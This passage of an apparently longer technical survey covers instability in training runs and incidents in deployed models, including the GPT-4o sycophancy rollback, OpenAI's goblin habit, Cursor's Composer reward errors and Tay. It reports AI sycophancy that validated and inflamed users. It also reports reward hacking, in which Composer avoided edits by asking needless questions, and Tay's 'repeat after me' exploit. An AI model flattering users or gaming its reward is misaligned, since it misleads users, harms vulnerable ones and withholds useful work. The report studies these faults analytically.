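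Results are less encouraging in tests of new knowledge. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), each adapter stored the contents of different documents, and the researchers merged exactly the adapters needed to answer each question. Answers were best with a single adapter and got steadily worse as the number rose to five, even though the researchers used TIES, the merging method that did well in the Llama experiment.

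Adapters may be especially prone to interference when merged because they can change the weights in only a few directions. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) argues that this makes different tasks more likely to use the same directions, while full fine-tuning can spread its changes more widely. Results in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) fit this account. Image classifiers were trained on eight tasks for between 8 and 2,048 steps and then merged. Long training reduced accuracy after merging, but less so for adapters with a higher rank, which can use more directions. An engineer who trains each adapter until it performs best alone may therefore get a worse merged model.

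Much of the harm in practice may come from adapters trained on a different model from the one they are used with. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter that its publisher had trained on Llama 3 but offered for Llama 3.1. In a controlled comparison, including it raised the loss on school mathematics from 9.2 to 21.7 points. They then examined 80 randomly chosen public adapters. Only 7.5% passed two basic checks, which required the stated base model to match exactly and the adapter to change the weights by more than a negligible amount.

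The same mismatch can arise inside a company that keeps training its base model. Adapters trained on last month's weights are then used with weights they were not trained on, so the company needs to record which checkpoint each adapter was trained on and retest or retrain the adapters whenever the base changes.

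## Records of unstable training runs

Few researchers can afford to repeat a training run that occupies a thousand processors for two months, so evidence about runaway updates at that scale comes mainly from the technical reports and logbooks that developers publish. Most of these cover a model's initial training, but they are still relevant to continued training, which uses the same update rules and starts from the checkpoints that the initial training produced.

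The usual symptom is a *loss spike*, a sudden rise in the loss. Some spikes pass within a few updates, but in other cases the loss never recovers, as in the one-weight model when the learning rate is too high for the curvature.

### OPT-175B and PaLM

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a language model with 175 billion weights on 992 graphics processors. Over two months, engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it restarted automatically another 70 times or more. Hardware failures caused these restarts, so their number is a poor measure of unstable learning.

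They describe divergences of the loss separately and give no count. When the loss diverged, they usually returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They chose checkpoints using two signs that tended to accompany divergence: a surge in the activations of the final layer and a collapse of the *loss scale*, a factor by which the software multiplies the loss so that tiny gradients do not round to zero. The software cuts this factor when numbers become too large to represent, so a factor near zero meant that this had happened repeatedly.

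The engineers also tried a simpler update rule, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale rescued some runs. They also limited the gradient more tightly and installed a newer version of the training software. Meta also released the team's daily logbook, which Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* presents as a way to help other researchers build on the work. The job was running only 52–59% of the time, according to *OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on the run.

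Google's report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, appeared in the same year. According to the summary in *COPUS* (2026), the loss spiked roughly 20 times, and each time the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

Loss spikes depend on the state of the model as well as on the data. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) produced spikes in small models by training them at deliberately high learning rates. Skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well. The researchers conclude that the spikes came partly from the data and partly from either the weights or the averages of past gradients that Adam keeps.

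### Forty rollbacks in one run

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a much fuller record, covering six language models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights. It counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times the usual fluctuation. It includes spikes from stretches of training that the engineers later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The largest model was trained in two phases on different mixtures of data.

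| Run | Updates | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded stretches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

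In phase 1 of the largest model's training, 69% of the spikes occurred in stretches that were discarded, so a loss curve drawn only from the final history would omit them.

Most spikes were brief. In one, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single update, and training continued normally. In another, it rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 updates, until the engineers rolled training back about 2,500 updates. The spike did not return. The longest rollback in the largest model discarded 4,217 updates, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

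The models with 7 and 32 billion weights trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller one needed 43 rollbacks and the larger one 13, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may have contributed.

One episode in the largest model also points to the state of the model as a cause of spikes. Near update 199,540, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software restarted training from the checkpoint at update 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached update 199,538 spiked within the next few updates. The engineers then went back to update 196,000, and training passed the same point without trouble. But more spikes appeared a few hundred updates later, and the software restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before an engineer chose an earlier one. Short rollbacks didn't remove whatever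 made the model vulnerable, because it was already in the saved state.

*K2-Horizon* also provides evidence on how to schedule the learning rate in continued training. The smallest model's learning rate fell throughout its run, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The other models kept a constant rate, and their spikes continued until late in training. In a later stage with mostly lower rates, the largest model needed only three rollbacks in 57,000 updates. The data and text length changed too, so the record does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

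### What developers leave out

Few developers publish the parts of a training run that they discard. *Memory³* (2024) explains that its loss curve omits every severe divergence, because the team restarted from the checkpoint before each one with a lower learning rate. The first stage of training ended after about 3.1 trillion tokens, when this stopped working. The team then added a new memory component and continued from the latest checkpoint, planning to train on 4 trillion more tokens, but the loss diverged beyond repair after about 120 billion. The team suspects that the checkpoint was already close to divergence and that lowering the learning rate had only delayed the failure. An engineer who received that checkpoint with the published loss curve would have had no warning of the instability.

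Whole runs can also disappear from the record. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the error on held-out text in one fine-tuning run rose from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 updates. The researchers excluded the run under a rule they wrote after seeing its test scores. They disclosed this, but a company that abandons a failed run has little reason to mention it.

Comparison runs are even rarer. Meta's engineers changed the learning rate, the limit on gradients and the software during one run, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. Even a restart meant to be exact needs checking. *OPEN-1B* (2026) trained a small model in seven segments, repeated some updates after each restart, and compared digital fingerprints of the results with those from the previous segment. Matching fingerprints can rule out a faulty restart as the cause of a later problem.

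### How attention scores run away

One cause of spikes is understood well enough to follow step by step. A language model's attention mechanism is divided into *heads*. For each word, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each word it may draw on, another list called a key. Multiplying a query by a key gives an *attention score*. The *softmax* function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

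share of word i = exp(scoreᵢ) / the sum of exp(score) over all words

A softmax gives two words with scores of 2 and 1 shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If both scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the first word's share rises to 0.99995. The softmax is then *saturated*. A small change in a score changes the shares about 4,000 times less than before, so almost no gradient passes through the softmax.

The exception is when two very large scores nearly tie. If they are 1,000 and 990, the first word gets almost all of the attention. An update that lowers the first score by 2%, to 980, shifts almost all of it to the second word. With scores of 2 and 1.98, the same 2% change would lower the first word's share only from 0.505 to 0.495. Gradients are also larger near such a tie, because the gradient for the query weights is proportional to the key, and large scores usually come with large keys. The gradient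 can therefore swing between almost zero and very large values from batch to batch. A large update can redirect attention in many passages at once, which gives the later layers inputs they have not learned to handle, and the loss jumps.

Growth in attention scores can become a runaway update, in which each increase makes the next one larger. For example, if the query weights are reduced to a single number a and the key weights to a single number b, the score is a × b. When both are 2, adding 0.1 to each raises the score by 0.41. When both are 30, the same update raises it by 6.01.

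*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), on a model that makes predictions from tables, suggests why the scores start to grow. Concentrating on a few relevant rows can reduce the loss, so training may favour ever larger scores. In the paper's longer runs and larger models, the factors that multiply the scores grew before the gradient and the loss rose abruptly. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes the same sequence from earlier research, in which the largest score often grew almost linearly.

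### Clipping in Kimi K2

Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, limited this growth in a model with about a trillion weights. They trained the model with Muon, an update rule that lets a model learn more from each token than Adam does but, in their experience, makes runaway scores more common. Muon's updates are equally strong in every direction, whereas Adam's are strong in only a few. The researchers suspect that this difference makes Muon more likely to enlarge directions in which the weights are already large.

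Their remedy, *QK-Clip*, acts after each update. It looks up the largest attention score that each head produced on the current batch. If the score exceeds 100, it computes

γ = 100 / largest score

and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by the square root of γ. If the largest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and both sets of weights are halved, so the score falls to 100. Heads with smaller scores stay as they were. Capping the scores themselves would be simpler, but the weights behind them could still grow.

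In a test model with 53 billion weights and no clipping, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. In Kimi K2 they rose quickly to the limit of 100, stayed there for a while, and settled at lower values after about 30% of training. According to *Kimi K2*, 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 updates, and none needed it afterwards. The loss had no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens, although the published curve omits the very beginning. In a pair of small models, a stricter limit of 30 barely changed the loss, so clipping did not appear to impair learning.

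Nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without clipping, so the absence of spikes in the training record does not show how many clipping prevented. The scores are better evidence of its effect, because they hit the limit and then fell.

### Later tests and other remedies

Reports from 2026 partly confirm that the method works. *DriveZero* (2026) applied QK-Clip, with a limit of 1,000, to a vision model for driving. Training with clipping avoided the spikes that occurred without it and ended with a lower loss. *Musec* (2026), however, found that Muon with clipping sometimes failed to converge in small language models at high learning rates. In one comparison, it improved on plain Muon but still oscillated. *Musec* proposes a competing method, but its result is plausible because limiting attention scores does nothing about instability elsewhere in the network.

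An alternative is to rescale the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. The model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) at first rescaled all the heads in a layer together, which fixed only their combined size, and a few heads still grew out of control. Rescaling each head separately stopped the growth in otherwise identical runs. NVIDIA's model applied learned multipliers after the rescaling, and these kept growing while the loss stayed almost flat.

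Spikes in other large models had different causes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion weights that use a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Rollbacks stopped the spikes only temporarily. The spikes coincided with extreme activations in the experts, and the router seemed to make them worse. The DeepSeek team limited certain activations to the range from −10 to 10. After a spike, it also rolled back briefly and let the router choose experts using slightly older weights, so that changes in the experts had less immediate effect on routing. This second measure slowed training by about 20% while active, but it was needed only for short periods. The team says it cannot fully explain why either measure works.

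*InfiX-V1* (2026) reports similar extreme activations, along with spikes caused by low numerical precision. Its engineers began limiting activations partway through training. In one of the few direct comparisons in these reports, the loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the limit.

Limited numerical precision can also cause a failure that stays hidden for most of a run. The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a score, and adding the same amount to all the scores should not change the tokens' probabilities. But in a common 16-bit format, numbers between 256 and 512 can only be multiples of 2. Scores of 2.5 and 1.2 give the first token a 79% chance against the second. If 300 is added to both, they both round to 302, and the tokens become equally likely.

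Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that Adam can make all these scores drift this way. Some of their models trained normally for a long time before the loss rose and never recovered. The failure came sooner at lower precision. Using either 32-bit precision or a simpler update rule in the last layer prevented it for as long as they trained. Their models had at most 1.4 billion weights and the learning rates were high, but the finding is a reason for caution about models that keep training for years.

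### Reinforcement learning with two programs

Reinforcement learning adds another source of instability. One program, built for speed, generates the model's answers, and a second computes the gradients. Both use the same weights, but their results can differ because they may add numbers in a different order or round them differently. For example, if a computer rounds every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 1, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

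The two programs therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows this for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights by comparing the probabilities for one sentence of an answer to a mathematics problem. Answers that engineers regard as on-policy data therefore come, in effect, from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

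Such differences multiply over a long answer. If one program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the other did, the probabilities of a 5,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 148. Real differences go in both directions and largely cancel, so random errors of that size would typically produce a factor of only about 1.07. The danger is greater when the errors are mostly in one direction or grow during training.

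*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch between the programs grew as the model changed and was closely linked to noise in the gradients. Noisy updates can therefore move the model to a state where the mismatch is larger, which makes the next updates noisier. A run can collapse in this way even if the reward is perfect, so the problem is separate from over-optimising a faulty reward.

One remedy is to weight each token by the probability the training program gives it, divided by the probability the generating program gave it. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, the token's weight is 0.8. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects for the difference in the probability of choosing each token, but not for the difference in the probability of reaching that point in the answer.

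*Beyond Precision* instead lowers the learning rate when the model's answers suddenly become longer, an early sign of instability in its experiments. This kept training stable at several model sizes, reduced the mismatch, and gave better peak results than the standard ratio correction or a constant learning rate. The result suggests that the size of the updates matters at least as much as the rounding errors that start the instability.

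### Shrinking variety

A model can also stop trying different answers. Engineers measure variety by the *entropy* of its next-token probabilities:

entropy = −the sum, over all possible tokens, of P × log P

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. At zero entropy, the model always produces the same token.

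Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful outputs more likely. Suppose a search agent succeeds 60% of the time with one strategy and 50% with another. Training shifts it towards the first until it rarely tries the second. If the second works better on harder questions, the agent no longer collects the data that would reveal this. In much the same way, the police in the urn model lost information about the areas they stopped visiting.

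*What Broke & Why* (2026) records such a decline in a real search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates. In a choice between two tokens, that is equivalent to the odds in favor of the likelier token rising from about 20:1 to 75:1. Entropy can also be too high, because a model that spreads its choices too widely becomes incoherent.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the decline in entropy mainly to tokens in answers that scored better than average. Adjusting the weight of these tokens during training controlled the entropy and improved performance. Entropy was also affected by the variety of the training data, the use of answers from older versions of the model, and the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Other researchers have added a reward for entropy. The models with the sharpest decline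 in entropy were also the worst calibrated.

### Warning signs

Gradient size is the most widely watched signal, but it gave almost no advance warning of spikes in the *K2-Horizon* run. Larger gradients were linked to higher odds of a spike only in the ten updates before it, when they may already have been part of the spike. Gradient size 11 to 100 updates before a spike did not measurably help predict it.

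Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, looked for earlier signs of instability. They deliberately reduced the precision of the attention calculations while training a model with 8 billion weights, and compared this run with a healthy one. They examined how the attention weights had changed over the past 500 updates. In the faulty run, these changes became concentrated in fewer directions. By update 15,000, one measure of their spread was 51% of the healthy run's value, while the same measure for the weights themselves was still 96%. At that point the loss and the gradient were falling and test scores were improving. The loss began to rise only at about update 19,000.

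This gave about 4,000 updates of warning, but the method needed a healthy run for comparison, which a company training one large model does not have. Attention scores are a more direct sign, but Huang and colleagues note that the fast software most developers use never stores all of them, so reading them requires extra computation or changes to the software.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Notice |
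|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | *K2-Horizon*, largest model | Ten updates at most |
| Concentrated changes in attention weights, severe fault | Huang and colleagues | About 4,000 updates |
| The same, milder fault | Huang and colleagues | At least 1,000 updates |
| Growing attention scales | *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* | Grew before the gradient and loss jumped |
| Rounding error in the last layer | Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues | Grew rapidly before the loss rose |
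| Longer answers, in reinforcement learning | *Beyond Precision* | Surged before training became unstable |
| Falling output entropy, in reinforcement learning | *What Broke & Why* | Visible over 250 updates |

Less evidence supports using distance from the starting model as a warning of collapse. Shenfeld and colleagues linked this distance to forgetting, and Gao and colleagues linked it to over-optimised rewards, but neither group measured whether it rises before a run becomes unstable.

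These intervals affect which checkpoints are worth keeping. The *K2-Horizon* team saved a checkpoint about every 250 updates, deleted most of the older ones, and usually kept one per 5,000 updates long term. Frequent checkpoints are enough to recover from a brief spike. But if a fault has been building up in the weights for 4,000 updates, every checkpoint from that period contains it, and the engineers need an older one.

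## Incident reports from deployed models

A training run can finish without a loss spike and still produce a model that behaves badly in use. The loss and the gradient measure how well a model fits its data and its reward, so they do not reveal when the reward is wrong. OpenAI and Cursor have published unusually detailed accounts of such faults in deployed models.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

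In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of its *sycophancy*, or flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to approve of agreeable answers, as the simulated users did in the experiments on user approval. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

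An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Someone asks about a weak business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total is the main reward plus w times the approval reward, the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. Two changes that each add 0.3 to w, starting from 0, would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise w to 0.6 and training would favour the flattering answer.

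OpenAI's engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, then compared them in *A/B tests*, which give different versions to different groups of users. A version called HH did best, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI's tests on stored questions also looked good.

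The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both largely measured user approval. The tests tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If flattery raises approval, it raises both the reward during training and the score in the test.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI's report says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed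 one in 2022. OpenAI chose to trust the user data over the testers' doubts.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

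OpenAI monitored the model over the next two days and concluded by Sunday that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This required no change to the weights, so it quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, 28 April, they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

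The rollback did not remove the whole problem because, as in the *K2-Horizon* training run, the latest saved version already contained part of the fault. That version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included GG. Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding.

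The *New York Times* investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases show how serious the consequences of a chatbot's behaviour can be, but they don't measure the harm from the April update, which was fully in use for only a few days.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.
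- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some versions first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements cover even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. That would address the cause more directly than an extra test, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure and is harder to trace to a single answer. The commercial pressure also remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

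### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much slower and initially harmless failure, in which successive models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not yet look for the cause.

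After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its average response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in the other settings.

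The Nerdy instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making the habit stronger. Its engineers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. This helped control for differences between tasks, since some invite playful answers more than others. In 76.2% of the data sets they examined, the answers with creature words tended to score higher on the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style.

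The engineers then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 20 to 40 per 1,000 Nerdy answers, they might rise from 2 to 4 per 1,000 ordinary ones. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so this is a form of cross-system interference between two functions of one model.

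OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model began mentioning creatures more often in its practice answers. Some of these then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

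A simple calculation shows why the repair needed more than one step. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of selection makes such answers 1.5 times as common in the next round's training data. If each new model reproduces the proportion in its training data, the rate reaches 7.6 per 1,000 after five rounds. Removing the reward lowers the factor from 1.5 to 1, but the rate stays at 7.6 per 1,000 because new models are still trained on the existing goblin examples. To lower the rate, the engineers also have to remove some of those examples.

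OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered the affected words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress the habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The model's weights still favoured the words, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction and restore the habit.

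The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is good but incomplete. The two rates would rise together if the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but also if some other reward favoured creatures in every setting. The comparison of rewards counts against this alternative, because the Nerdy reward stood out from the rest. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without that reward, changing nothing else, but OpenAI does not describe such a run.

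### Composer's two reward errors

OpenAI's loop ran from one model to the next over months. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so an error in the reward can affect several versions in a day.

Programmers provide the signal, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. The signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of interactions to make progress even when the data come from the current version. In the A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and response times fell by 10.3%, but Cursor gives no margins of error.

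Composer can raise its success rate, the share of its edits that stay in the code, by skipping risky edits, including some useful ones. Suppose it makes 100 edits and 80 stay. If it skips the 20 riskiest, half of which would have stayed, then 70 of the remaining 80 stay. The success rate rises from 80% to 87.5%, but programmers get ten fewer useful edits. The success rate therefore means little without the number of edits.

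In Cursor's earlier work on Tab, Jackson and colleagues report that the number of suggestions fell 21% and the acceptance rate rose 28%. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions was 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times what it had been, so Tab had stopped making many unwanted suggestions without losing useful ones. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update.

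Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, so a good reward should encourage them only up to a point. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, editing has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success is above one half. Under Composer's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor does not explain the flaw, but a reward that penalised bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have the same effect, because asking would always score at least as high as editing.

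Cursor's engineers caught this by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, which stabilised after they altered the reward.

Composer's other error was making broken tool calls on hard tasks. It learned to do this even though Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls before training. Failed attempts with valid calls probably did reach the training program, and the updates made those attempts less likely. Because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, this would have made everything else more likely, including broken calls. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the engineers discovered this error.

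Composer's cycle also depends on quick feedback. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours before a programmer sees the result. The programmer's responses will then be fewer and later, though each will be a clearer judgement because it will cover a whole task. Cursor is adapting its training to this. It is also exploring versions trained for particular organisations, which would learn from far fewer people, so one group's unusual habits would have more influence.

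### What people know about Tay

The most famous story of a chatbot learning bad behaviour from its users is much less certain than these cases. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter and two other messaging services on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after more than 96,000 tweets. Ingram (2016) quotes the company's first explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

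Many later accounts treat Tay as a case of data poisoning. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks that the company compiled with the research organisation MITRE and others. The catalogue includes Tay and describes its conversations with Twitter users as training data.

The public evidence for this is thin. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan. People on 4chan began provoking Tay at about 11:00 but had little success for several hours. At about 16:50, somebody found that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. The blog first reported that Tay had learned the repeated text and reused it, but withdrew this claim later the same day for lack of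 evidence.

Some of Tay's offensive messages were not repetitions. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, cites this as a response to an innocent question. *Exploring Possibility Space*, written without access to Tay's code, interprets it as a clumsy sentence that Tay could have assembled from its original training text. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* notes that it is not publicly known whether the repeating function was built in or learned.

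Tay is therefore good evidence that users can make a public chatbot produce offensive text, but it is weak evidence about continued training because nobody outside Microsoft has shown that its weights changed during those hours.

### Feedback loops in video recommendation

Recommendation systems provide better measurements of feedback because their owners can randomly split millions of users into groups and compare the results. A system that learns from clicks may keep leaving out videos it has never shown, much as the police in the urn model stopped visiting one of the areas.

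Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured how many good videos this process hides on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided the videos as well as the users, and each group saw only its own share of the videos. Dividing only the users, as in an ordinary A/B test, would not have worked, because once one group made a new video popular, the system would have recommended it to the other group too. They kept the shares in proportion, for example 5% of users with 5% of videos, because a small group exploring the whole collection would have had almost no effect on any single video.

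One group used the normal system, while the other used a version that reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive interactions, it no longer qualified for these places, and the researchers counted only its success after that point.

| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Increase in videos passing this level |
|---|---|---|
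| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

When new videos had reserved places, about 151 passed a million positive interactions for every 100 that did so under the normal system. The normal system had been missing videos that could become very popular, as well as ones with small audiences. Some of the difference arose because creators responded to the reserved places by making more successful videos.

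In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the video collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. They conclude that having more discoverable videos benefits users in the long run, even though showing uncertain videos often reduces engagement at first.

They also tested a less rigid way to explore. The system estimates a score for each video and how uncertain that score is, then draws a random score from each video's plausible range and ranks the videos by those draws. Suppose one video has a score of 0.60 with almost no uncertainty, and a new one has 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The new video will rank higher about three times in ten, so the system keeps collecting data on it. In a six-week trial, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

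Showing users unfamiliar material does not always help. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, whose ranking model trains overwhelmingly on videos that users have already been shown. Only 6.2% of the videos shown came from categories the user had not seen recently. The model predicted 14.7% more clicks than occurred in these categories, compared with 4.2% more in familiar ones. When the system artificially promoted unfamiliar videos, the excess rose to 24.1%.

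Part of this excess may come from selection. The system records clicks only for videos it shows, and it tends to show those whose scores are too high by chance. The poor results of random promotion are more direct evidence. Adding randomly chosen videos from unfamiliar categories raised the number of new categories users encountered by only 0.12%, and total views fell by 0.17%. Neither change was statistically significant.

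Fan and colleagues did better by reusing videos that the model had scored highly but never shown for lack of room. They collected these videos over 30 days, then offered the ones from unfamiliar categories. Users encountered 3.47% more new categories and watched 2.62% more videos to the end. When the videos were collected over only one day, the gain in new categories was 0.55%, which was not statistically significant. This is an easy way to widen what people see, but it relies on the model's existing scores. A good video that the model wrongly scores low will stay hidden unless it is shown some other way, such as in a reserved place or through a random draw.

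Both studies show the effect of a system in which past recommendations shape later ones. They don't isolate the effect of retraining, because a video that gains viewers can spread through popularity counts and similar features even if the ranking model's weights stay fixed.

### How the faults came to light

The incidents in the company reports combined several kinds of failure. Biased feedback distorted the training signal for GPT-4o, and changes that had passed separate tests reinforced one another. The goblin case combined a biased reward, a feedback loop and interference between settings. Both of Composer's errors were reward hacking.

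| Case | First known sign | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattery | Expert testers' doubts before release | Rollback began four days after the release started |
| ChatGPT, goblins | User complaints and a researcher's suspicion | About four months from the first count to the end of the Nerdy setting |
| Composer, needless questions | Falling share of responses with edits | Not stated |
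| Composer, broken tool calls | Not stated | Not stated |

People noticed the flattery quickly because it arrived in one release. The goblins increased gradually, and each appearance was harmless, so comparing each release with the previous one would have been less useful. If a habit grows by 20% with every release, an alarm set for a 25% increase between releases will never sound, even though the habit nearly triples after six releases. At Composer's fastest pace, six releases take 30 hours. Engineers can avoid this problem by also comparing each release with a fixed older one.

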